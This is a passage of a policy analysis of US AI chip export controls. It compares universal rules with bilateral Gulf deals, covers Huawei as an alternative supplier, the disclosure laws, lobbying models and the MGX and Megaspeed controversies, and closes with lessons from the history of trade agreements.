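Monopoly and bargaining policies both start with a worldwide licence requirement, so a foreign government can't immediately tell whether Washington wants a concession or intends to refuse any offer.

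Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred country tiers with several changes. They would have added Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union to the favoured group, and raised India's cap. To make shell companies less useful, they would have cut the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to about 300, then doubled it annually for three years.

They also wanted to tell middle-group governments that reforms could earn them favoured status, without specifying exactly which reforms. This would preserve Washington's leverage but make it somewhat harder for buyers to plan. A published list of requirements would work like the uniform demand in the illustration, since a country willing to concede more would have no reason to.

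Their proposal therefore allows deals with countries whose loyalties are in question, including the Gulf states. They opposed relying on deals without a general framework.

### Does the government have the capacity?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that relying only on deals would leave Washington with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than its officials could handle. The Biden administration took months to help broker Microsoft's contract with G42, and it never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE. Without a general policy, officials from the four departments that vote on licences (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) would have to argue each case from scratch.

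In bilateral deals, negotiators might undervalue the chips and trade them for minor concessions, such as larger foreign purchases of American soybeans. They might also overvalue the chips, reach no deal, and lose the customer to China.

Bean points out in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that the Commerce Department and its partners must enforce the export terms of each deal once it is signed, and that American companies have to pay for compliance. If each deal has its own terms, inspectors and companies can't rely on one set of procedures.

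The record since then partly supports the prediction. The United States made chip deals with three Gulf governments between May 2025 and November 2026, or about one every six months. At that pace, three dozen deals would take 18 years. But the expected worldwide backlog didn't happen, because Washington didn't require licences for most countries. It therefore avoided negotiating with them, but also gave up the leverage it would have had in those negotiations.

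The administration responds that deals win investment and bring partners into an American technology system. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in Riyadh for a "partner ecosystem" and fewer restrictions on chips, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. A National Security Council spokesman told Axios that American leadership in AI and keeping chips from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". In November 2026 BIS repeated the commitment to spreading American technology worldwide. If the main aim is for other countries to build on American chips, the sale itself achieves that aim, and any investment is an additional benefit.

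This is a reasonable defence of selling chips, but it weakens the argument that the sales provide leverage. A buyer who knows that the United States is eager to sell can ask for more and concede less. The United States can easily refuse a sale only if it doesn't mind the customer going to Huawei.

### What the leverage has bought

The clearest result is G42's agreement to drop Huawei, which served American security but came before the current policy of deals.

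The investment pledges are much larger but harder to attribute to the chips, because no published text specifies how much the Gulf states must invest in return. Gulf state funds were already large investors in the United States, so some of this money would probably have come anyway. Attributing the rest to the chips would require a list of projects and their dates, which neither side has published.

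Washington also hoped for political alignment. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states would "always" hedge and would not walk away from either the United States or China. G42's split from Huawei fits that view, since the UAE kept its other ties with China. When BIS upgraded the UAE in 2026, it mostly cited military cooperation and trade. Washington therefore traded chips for unrelated benefits, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared, although wartime military cooperation is worth more than soybean sales.

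The returns from China are easier to estimate. The government's 15% share of H20 revenue would have come to about $7.5 million in the quarter after the agreement. The 25% tariff on licensed chips would have come to at most $600 million in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was getting little in return for chips that China didn't want. That was half right, because Beijing held back most of the H200s but Chinese companies wanted them.

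Chips seem to be a poor bargaining tool against China. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the think tank Chatham House reposted by Wired-Gov, argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. If Beijing agrees, it has little reason to make concessions to get the controls lifted. The Gulf states have plenty of money but no chip industry of their own, so Washington has far more leverage over them.

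### Huawei as an alternative

Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to use a market as a chokepoint. He notes that Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market. Most of its competitors are also American, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google still depends on Washington. The main alternative outside American control is Huawei.

Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. Its next model, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei is already looking for foreign customers, including in Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

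In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for data centres in Egypt, and the State Department began assembling a counter-bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Even if each Ascend matched an H100, the order would provide less than 3% of the computing power the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025. The bid was still enough to make American officials compete for the contract, so Egypt improved its position without buying any Huawei chips.

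Malaysia may go further, as it was considering Huawei hardware as the backbone of a $494 million project to give the country more control over its data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The chip was the Ascend 910C, and the government had not announced a decision (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026). A purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones (Сизов, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026).

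The new American licence requirement for Malaysia, which followed two months later, makes Huawei's offer relatively more attractive to a Malaysian ministry.

The three-buyer illustration shows why small buyers are likely to switch to Chinese chips first. Suppose those chips become good enough to cut every buyer's gain from American access by 2, so the gains fall from 9, 6 and 2 to 7, 4 and 0. The most the exporter can get from a uniform demand falls from 12 to 8, and the total gain to be divided in separate deals falls from 17 to 11. The exporter loses about a third of its leverage under either approach, and all of its leverage over the small buyer. The Egyptian and Malaysian projects are also small, and a modest government data centre doesn't need the fastest chips, though a Gulf company that wants to train frontier models still does.

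### How long the leverage lasts

Buyers also respond to how a dominant supplier behaves. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, argues that the United States still has more power over global networks than any other country, but that this power is weakening for four reasons. The United States overestimates how far its networks reinforce themselves. It uses them against allies, who then look for ways to depend on it less. It makes larger demands without winning more concessions, which shows others that they can resist. China is also building alternatives.

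Drezner's third point is the most relevant to deals. Much of a chokepoint's value lies in the threat, because countries avoid crossing a supplier that could cut them off. Each failed demand makes the threat less convincing, and actually cutting customers off reminds them of the danger. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The block lasted 18 days. Foreign customers who had planned to rent American AI instead of buying chips learned that Washington could interrupt that too.

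None of this shows how quickly leverage decays, and Drezner's examples point in both directions. Europe replaced much of its Russian gas within a year of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, far faster than Moscow had expected. But the dollar has barely lost ground after two decades of sanctions, and China's cross-border payment system has only 194 direct participants, compared with more than 11,500 member institutions in SWIFT, the established network. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects semiconductor controls to outlast China's leverage over rare earths.

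AI chips probably fall somewhere between gas and the dollar. Customers replace them every few years, so they have regular chances to switch suppliers, but their software is built for Nvidia chips and their engineers are used to them. Huawei would also have to make enough good chips to supply foreign buyers as well as China.

Drezner proposes that a dominant state limit its own power, through rules it sets for itself or agrees with others, so that other countries feel safe depending on it. A universal rule can provide that reassurance if it lasts, and a bilateral deal can provide it to one partner. Either way, the exporter forgoes some concessions it could win today to keep its customers for longer. That makes little sense for a supplier about to lose its lead, which should demand what it can before then. But if American chips stay well ahead into the 2030s, Washington has more to lose by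 driving a hard bargain now.

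## Who can see the terms, and who can influence them?

When Qatar was negotiating for chips in 2026, its officials could read the regulation that BIS had written for the UAE, but not the agreement behind it or the licences that G42 and Humain had received. A government in that position doesn't know what to ask for. Likewise, rival companies, members of Congress and people worried about diversion can't object to terms they haven't seen.

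### What the law makes public

These questions are easier to answer for rules than for bilateral deals. A federal agency generally cannot penalise anyone for breaking a regulation it has not published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, unless that person already knew the terms. Agencies also normally publish a draft first, take comments and post them online, so readers can see what each company asked for. The White House reviews drafts it considers significant and lists both the drafts and the outside groups that meet officials about them.

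The Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the duty to take public comments, so they get less scrutiny. BIS often takes comments anyway. It allowed 120 days for comments on the Diffusion Rule and is now taking them on the November 2026 rule, but it took none on the UAE rule of July 2026. According to the Federal Register, the government also classed the UAE rule as "not significant", so it did not need White House review.

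BIS makes some chip policy through unpublished "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain product or customer. A letter binds the company at once. The public learned of the April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 because Nvidia told its shareholders how much the licence requirement would cost.

Deals come under a different law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. Presidents conclude most international agreements without Senate consent, and in the late 1960s senators discovered that some of these contained secret military commitments. Congress responded with the Act, which required the State Department to send it the text of every such agreement within 60 days. The Act covered only binding agreements, so a government could avoid it by signing a nonbinding one.

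An amendment that took effect in September 2023 partly closed that gap. The State Department must now report binding agreements to Congress every month and publish the texts on its website, usually within about four months. The same rules apply to a non-binding document if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if a leader of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. Classified texts are exempt from publication, and the law doesn't cover non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

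The UN Charter requires member states to register their binding agreements with the UN, which publishes them. The penalty for failing to register an agreement is mild, since a state only loses the ability to rely on it before a UN body.

Neither law covers export licences. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications confidential unless the Secretary decides that publishing them is in the national interest, but the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can demand the records. Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power in July 2026 to ask BIS for documents about loopholes left by the end of the Diffusion Rule, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

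In August 2025, Congress required the Commerce Department to send it a yearly report on licence applications, including the exporter, item, value, buyer and decision. But the law covers only buyers that are on a US blacklist and located in an embargoed country, so it leaves out G42, Humain and QAI, as well as any Chinese internet company that is not blacklisted. The public gets only aggregate statistics.

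| Document | What the public can read | What Congress can get |
|---|---|---|
| Export regulation | The full text | The full text |
| "Is informed" letter | Nothing, unless the company or BIS discloses it | The text, if a committee leader demands it |
| Agreement between governments | The text, within about four months | The text, in the next monthly report |
| Significant non-binding document | The text, within about four months | The text, in the next monthly report |
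| Export licence and its conditions | Nothing, unless the company or BIS discloses them | The text, if a committee leader demands it |
| Contract between companies | Whatever the companies release | Whatever the companies hand over, or a subpoena |

### Which Gulf terms are public?

The July 2026 rule for the UAE is the only set of Gulf chip terms that Washington has published in full. Outsiders have to rely on press releases and news reports for the others.

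Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* listed what nobody outside the talks knew in 2025, including the physical and cyber security conditions, who could use the data centres remotely, what compliance information Washington would receive and what penalties it could impose. Some of this is now clearer. The Commerce Department has named the subjects of Qatar's security conditions, and BIS's rule on remote access applies everywhere, but the penalties are still unknown.

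A plan to send the UAE 500,000 chips a year seems to meet the test of significant impact on foreign policy, even if the document is not binding. The State Department may have decided otherwise, or classified the text. If Qatar's chip commitment is in an agreement that took effect in late November 2026, the text is due on the department's website in late March 2027.

Official statements are a poor substitute for access to the terms. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department announced the deal to put up to 300,000 chips in Qatar.

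Members of Congress also know little about the terms. In a letter about the UAE's chips, House Oversight Democrats asked who had initiated, reviewed and approved the licences, and whether BIS had shared the applications with the State, Defense and Energy Departments as the law requires. When a published rule exempts a buyer, nobody needs to ask these questions because there is no individual licensing decision.

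### Reasons for secrecy

Negotiators have a reasonable argument for keeping talks private. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that representatives who bargain in public take harder positions to prove their loyalty to the people they represent, even when they would privately accept a compromise. In his account, they can concede more easily behind closed doors, but the public then can't tell whether they served it well.

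Washington might get weaker promises from the Gulf states if the terms of chip deals had to be public, because these states sell a lot of oil to China. An Emirati minister, for example, might agree to remove Chinese equipment from a data centre but refuse to announce it. Just Security asked how Emirati and Saudi diplomats had explained the deals to their Chinese counterparts.

Secrecy also helps the exporter bargain. A buyer that doesn't know what its neighbour got can't demand the same, so Washington can make a concession to one government without offering it to the rest.

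These are better arguments for secret talks than for secret results. Governments outside a deal have to guess what it contains, and a cautious rival will assume the safeguards are weak. A government willing to accept the same safeguards can't copy them. Malaysia, which needs licences now, could prepare its data centres for American approval much faster if it could read the conditions G42 met.

Security does not require much secrecy either. BIS published the Diffusion Rule's security conditions in detail, down to the response time for an intrusion alarm. An operator would have good reason to hide its building's layout, but the standard the building has to meet could be public.

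### Protection for sale

Economists have a standard model of how organised interests influence trade policy. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman set it out in *Protection for Sale* (1994). Their government cares about two things, the political contributions it receives and the welfare of the public, and it chooses the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

G = C + a × W

C is the total of contributions from lobbies, W is the public's welfare, and a is the weight the government gives to welfare compared with contributions. Each lobby tells the government in advance how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The contributions can be legal campaign donations.

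Suppose lifting an export control would earn a company $100 million but cost the country $20 million overall, counting both the company's gain and the harm to security. If a is 3, meaning the government values a dollar of public welfare as much as three dollars of contributions, it needs at least $60 million in contributions to lift the control. The company would pay that to earn $100 million. If the cost to the country were $40 million, the government would need $120 million, and the company would give up. Companies therefore have to contribute more to win policies that do more damage, or to win over a government that cares more about the public.

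Grossman and Helpman derived the tariffs that such a government would choose. Organised industries get protection, and the rest are worse off. Protection is higher where domestic output is large relative to imports, because the industry then gains more from each price increase. It is lower where buyers respond strongly to prices, because a tariff then does more harm. If every interest in the country were organised, their efforts would cancel out and the government would choose free trade.

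Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) tested the "Protection for Sale" model with data on American trade barriers from 1983. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model's predictions, but their estimates implied that the government gave public welfare many times more weight than political contributions.

The model treats each industry as one lobby, so it doesn't distinguish between relief for everyone and relief for one company at a time, which matters for chips. Suppose an export control costs ten companies $50 million each, and repealing it would cost the country $60 million overall. With a still at 3, the government would need $180 million in contributions to repeal the control. Together, the companies would gain $500 million, so they could easily afford it. But no single company would pay $180 million to gain $50 million, and each would prefer the others to pay.

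An exemption for one company does perhaps a tenth of the damage that repeal would, so the government needs only $18 million. The company gets the whole benefit and doesn't have to persuade nine rivals to contribute. It may earn more than $50 million, because its rivals are still under the control. It also loses its reason to campaign for repeal, and may prefer the control to stay.

### Who got exemptions from the China tariffs?

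The best evidence on this comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods in 2018. American companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials were supposed to consider whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial plans.

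In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), Veljko Fotak, Grace Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 1,022, or about one in seven. They tested whether political donations helped to predict approval, after allowing for differences between the companies. American companies may not give directly to federal candidates, but they can set up political action committees that collect money from employees and donate it.

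Giving one standard deviation more to Republicans was associated with an approval rate about four percentage points higher, at nearly one in five. A similar increase in donations to Democrats lowered the rate by about three points, to roughly one in nine.

The second result is evidence against the explanation that donations only get donors a hearing, so that officials understand their case better. If that were so, giving to Democrats should have helped a little or made no difference. Fotak and colleagues concluded that officials were rewarding supporters of the party in power and punishing its opponents.

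The study can't rule out every other explanation, because companies that give to Republicans may differ from other companies in ways the data don't capture. Most donors' applications still failed, so donations improved the odds but didn't guarantee success.

An exemption also covered the product, so any importer of the same goods could use it. Because the applicant's competitors got some of the benefit, lobbying should have been less worthwhile than it would be for a licence in one company's name. G42's licence helps only G42 and its suppliers.

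Nobody outside the government could repeat the study for AI chips, because BIS has to keep applications and its decisions on them confidential, whereas the trade office published both.

### The chip industry and the Diffusion Rule

Chip companies campaigned openly against the Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice-president, wrote in a blog post on 5 January 2025, before BIS had published the rule, that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day BIS announced it, and praised the chip policy of Trump's first term.

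Oracle's figure is hard to believe. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the rule would have let them keep buying as much as they wanted for use at home. Oracle did have a specific problem, though, because it had announced more than $6.5 billion of investment in Malaysia three months earlier, and the rule would have stopped it from placing more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country.

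Other companies tried to change the rule without ending it. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits for friendly countries but keep the security standards for data centres, which it was well placed to meet. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a smaller licence-free allowance to make smuggling harder. Anthropic sells no chips, and stricter controls would have held back some of its foreign competitors.

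The administration repealed the rule, but the campaign against it may not have been the reason. The administration was hostile to most of its predecessor's regulations, allied governments had complained, and Republican senators had asked for the rule's withdrawal. In the week of the repeal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Riyadh to announce Humain's order. Companies that had opposed a universal rule got valuable deals because there wasn't one, but they would have opposed it even without those deals.

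### The GAIN AI Act

The next fight was over the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress that would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other embargoed countries. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored it and Warren supported it. In October 2025 the Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill.

Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because sales to China were not keeping chips from American customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of chips and would have been first in the queue, backed the bill. White House officials asked Congress to leave it out of the defence bill, and Huang argued against it in Washington in early December. A few days later, negotiators from the two chambers released a final defence bill without it.

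The next day, 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The January 2026 BIS rule permitting this contains a weaker version of the bill's idea, requiring exporters to certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders. Nvidia therefore ended up with a requirement similar to the one it had fought, but BIS can remove this one without a vote in Congress.

Grossman and Helpman's point about rival lobbies fits this episode fairly well. The bill applied to every chip maker and every American buyer, so both sides knew how it would affect them and organised. Senators, reporters and competitors could all read its text. A private licence for one Chinese customer would have given Amazon and Microsoft much less warning.

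### MGX and the UAE rule

The UAE rule of July 2026 contains one sentence about MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state. In it, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The sentence is in BIS's introduction to the rule, so it won't appear in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Steptoe notes that BIS did not put MGX on the list of approved companies. MGX therefore still needs licences, though it can expect to get them.

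CNBC, in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), explained why this attracted attention. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. USD1 is a stablecoin, meaning the issuer promises to redeem each token for one dollar. The issuer puts the buyers' dollars in safe investments and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

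Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the royal behind both G42 and MGX, had already bought 49% of World Liberty days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office. The Trump family's proceeds were about $187 million, according to the letter. The public learned of the purchase only a year later, from the *Wall Street Journal*.

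Warren called the rule corrupt. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) puts the president's "windfall related to this deal" at $263 million, a higher figure than the letter's. CNBC traced her figure to Trump's recently filed financial disclosure. Common Dreams reported that Warren also rejected the idea that Trump was unaware of the Emirati stake, pointing out that his son signed the deal.

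In its own statement, the Commerce Department gave only military reasons for upgrading the UAE and no separate reason for mentioning MGX. At a House hearing later that month, Representative Bill Keating asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had discussed the UAE's chip controls with Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, whose family also helped found World Liberty. Kessler declined to comment.

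CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced the decision. There is also an innocent explanation for the sentence. MGX invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and is one of the main Emirati investors in AI, so officials writing chip policy for the UAE would have had it in mind anyway. However, a Senate Banking Committee letter cites a Politico report that government staff warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead.

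Public documents can't settle the dispute, but outsiders know about it because BIS published the sentence. Warren responded on the day the rule appeared. If officials had simply decided to approve MGX's applications, she would have had nothing to quote. Outsiders will also struggle to learn how much difference the promise makes, because BIS keeps the resulting licences confidential.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

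The November 2026 scandal concerned the enforcement of an existing rule. BIS suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, was passing chips to China. Reporters then revealed that Huang had had a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

The government has confirmed part of the story. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

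*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* report behind the allegation about influence. In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer emailed the agents on the case, saying that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

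A Commerce official gave Reuters a similar account of the August contact, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia did not deny it and said it consults department officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

Huang gave an 11-hour interview to two House committees on 1 December. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang then admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

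| Claim | Basis | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce investigated Megaspeed from 2024 | Joint government statement | None |
| Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 | Joint government statement and Nvidia | None |
| Some Nvidia chips reached China | Huang's testimony, according to Meeks | Huang's opening statement cleared Megaspeed, as far as he knew |
| Nvidia contacted the investigators directly | Commerce officials speaking to reporters | Nvidia describes such contact as normal |
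| Kessler approved the contact | Nvidia's email, according to the same officials | Kessler told staff to go by the book |
| The contact caused Commerce to pause | Only the order of events | BIS says it enforces "strictly by the book" |
| The Megaspeed executive was a Chinese agent | US officials' suspicions | China denies it |

Nobody had announced charges over Megaspeed by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the joint statement does not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing. A transfer to the Justice Department would also be expected if the case had become more serious, because Commerce cannot bring criminal charges. Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers since February 2025.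 Its government stresses that the investigation is not about espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

Huang's position is unclear. He had left the post of chief executive by 17 November, when Colette Kress was interim chief executive. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported on 25 November that Nvidia had reinstated him, but Gioino still described him as the former chief executive on 2 December.

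Nvidia's legal defence depends on what officials told it privately. Under US export law, a company can be liable if it was aware of a high probability that a customer would divert its chips, and officials can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as evidence of this awareness. Nvidia points out that BIS never put Megaspeed on its public blacklist or sent an "is informed" letter about it. Nvidia says it stopped the sales voluntarily, although it did so a month after investigators asked for its records.

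Members of both parties now want those records. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told Commerce to preserve its files and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested briefings from Nvidia and Commerce. The administration is also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

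Investigators need secrecy more than negotiators do. Naming Megaspeed in 2024 could have let the company hide the chips if it was guilty, and would have driven away its customers if it was innocent. But the secrecy also extended to Singapore's government, which asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, even though Singaporean officers had taken part in the inspection three months earlier.

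### Do lobbyists attack rules and bargain over deals?

Nvidia and Oracle tried to stop the Diffusion Rule, while companies interested in the Gulf mostly tried to be included in the deals there. According to Just Security, Elon Musk reportedly objected to the UAE deal because he thought it favoured OpenAI over his own company, xAI. The list of eight approved American companies that BIS published in July 2026 included both OpenAI and xAI.

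This pattern follows from how many companies each approach burdens. A universal rule burdens many companies, so they all gain from its repeal and can share the work of lobbying for it. A bilateral deal directly burdens few. Companies left out can gain more by joining the deal than by ending it, and once they join, they have a reason to defend it.

There are many exceptions. Microsoft and Anthropic tried to change the details of the Diffusion Rule. Some administration officials were sceptical of the Gulf deals from the start, and Just Security suggested that they might try to delay licences or reopen whole agreements. In the Megaspeed affair, if the allegations are true, Nvidia tried to influence the people enforcing the rule rather than the rule itself.

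A universal rule doesn't remove the incentive to seek private favours if officials can still grant exceptions. The Diffusion Rule would have required BIS to make many individual decisions, such as those on national validated status, and these would have been as confidential as the Gulf licences. Its advantage was that companies below the limit or in partner countries would not have needed a decision. The November 2026 rule likewise means most buyers in Europe don't need to request permission, but Malaysian buyers now depend on officials' judgement.

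Congress could reduce the secrecy without giving up licensing by requiring BIS to publish the buyer, quantity and main conditions of every large chip licence after a one-year delay. The delay would protect most commercial secrets. Publication would not stop companies from seeking favours. Donors to the president's party did better than other applicants for tariff exemptions even though the trade office published its decisions, but publication allowed researchers to measure the difference.

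## What does the history of trade agreements show?

The Gulf chip deals might lead to a general rule or get in the way of one. Governments faced a similar uncertainty over tariffs in the 1930s, and their bilateral deals grew into a general rule, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) still applies.

### From bilateral deals to the GATT

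Before 1934, Congress set American tariffs itself. Other governments had little reason to bargain with the president, because a tariff treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and, in practice, of the House. Presidents negotiated eleven agreements under an 1897 law, and opponents kept all of them from coming to a vote, as Irwin (1998) recounts in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*.

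Congress raised tariffs again in the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Most American duties were fixed sums per unit, so they took a larger share of each product's value when prices collapsed in the Depression. By 1932 the average duty on taxed imports had reached 59%, and other countries had put up their own trade barriers.

President Roosevelt's secretary of state, Cordell Hull, went to London in 1933 for an economic conference of 66 countries. He concluded that no country's public would support a worthwhile multilateral agreement. He settled for what he called "the next best method", which was bilateral agreements with a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to give one partner any better terms later given to another. Hull wanted the unconditional form, under which the partner gets the better terms without offering anything in return. Until 1923 the United States had used a conditional form,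 which required the partner to offer something equivalent, according to Doenecke and Adamson in *Most-Favored-Nation Principle*.

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 was three pages long. Its main terms were:

- The president could change any duty by up to 50% in an agreement with another country, without a vote in Congress.
- The lower duties applied to imports from all countries on unconditional most-favoured-nation terms.
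- The president's power to make agreements expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.
- Either party could end an agreement after three years, with six months' notice.

The 1934 Act attracted little lobbying because it set no tariff rates, so companies had no particular rate to fight for yet. A House committee heard only 17 witnesses on the bill, compared with 1,131 on the Smoot-Hawley tariff, which set rates for individual products.

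By 1940 the United States had trade agreements with 21 countries, which accounted for over 60% of its trade. But it refused to negotiate with Germany because of Germany's discriminatory trade practices, and Japan and Australia were not interested. Britain signed mainly for diplomatic reasons as war approached.

After the war, 23 countries met in Geneva and bargained in pairs, product by product, much as the United States had done under the 1934 Act. Each country then extended its cuts to all the others through the most-favoured-nation clause and promised not to raise those duties again. The American cuts took effect on 1 January 1948 without a vote in Congress. Governments also planned an International Trade Organization with much wider powers, but President Truman gave up on it in 1950 because it had too little American support.

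The Republicans, who had promised to repeal the 1934 Act, won control of Congress in 1946. By then many American manufacturers and unions expected to gain from exports, which made repeal less attractive. The Republicans let the Geneva talks go ahead in exchange for an "escape clause", which allows a government to withdraw a concession if a surge of imports threatens serious injury to its producers.

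Irwin notes that the average American tariff fell from 59% in 1932 to 12% in 1954, but only about 29% of that fall came from negotiated cuts. Inflation accounted for most of the rest. A duty of 10 cents on a 20-cent product is 50%, but if the price doubles, the same duty is only 25%. The agreements mattered more for deterring a later Congress from raising tariffs again than for the cuts themselves.

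### A concession that spreads

Suppose country A imports $100 million of watches a year, $80 million from B and $20 million from C, and charges a 40% duty. B offers to lower its duty on A's wheat if A halves the duty on watches. If the trade stays the same size, the duty on B's watches falls by $16 million a year.

Under an unconditional clause, A must also halve the duty on C's watches, which saves $4 million. C has given nothing in return and has less reason to open its own wheat market later, because it already has the concession it would have bargained for.

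The problem would have been much worse if A had negotiated with C first. C would have given something in return for a concession worth $4 million to its own exporters, and B would have received $16 million without giving anything. American negotiators therefore cut a duty only in talks with the product's "principal supplier", so that most of the benefit went to the country that had given something in return. This did not satisfy Roosevelt's foreign trade adviser, George Peck, who called the unconditional clause "unilateral economic disarmament".

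An unconditional most-favored-nation clause in the chip deals would similarly have made Washington less willing to grant the UAE its exemptions of July 2026, because Saudi Arabia would have received them too without matching the UAE's investments.

The older conditional form suits chips better, at least for the security terms. The United States could promise the UAE's level of access to any country that accepted the same safeguards. The usual difficulty with conditional clauses is deciding whether two offers are equivalent. That is fairly easy for guard patrols or twice-yearly chip counts, but much harder for investments, because Washington values a billion dollars in a data centre differently from a billion in a copper mine.

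### Protecting countries outside a deal

A country that has made concessions to get good terms also has to worry about its partner's next deal with another country. Bagwell and Staiger (1999) analyse this problem in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT*.

Suppose A imports one bale of cloth from B and one from C. Each exporter receives $100, and a 10% duty brings the price in A to $110. C cut its own tariffs some years ago to get that rate. A and B then agree privately to remove the duty on B's cloth. B's exporter raises its price to $104, which still undercuts C. To match that price after duty, C's exporter has to accept about $94.55.

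| | Change from the private deal |
|---|---|
| B's exporter | +$4.00 |
| A's buyers, on two bales | +$12.00 |
| A's government, in lost duty | −$10.55 |
| C's exporter | −$5.45 |

A gains $1.45 overall and B gains $4, so together they gain what C loses. A has also kept its word, since the duty on C's cloth is still 10%.

The example holds quantities fixed, but Bagwell and Staiger reach the same result in a fuller model with three countries. If the countries start from an efficient agreement, two of them can always find a further deal that benefits both and harms the third. Countries that foresee this will be reluctant to exchange concessions at all.

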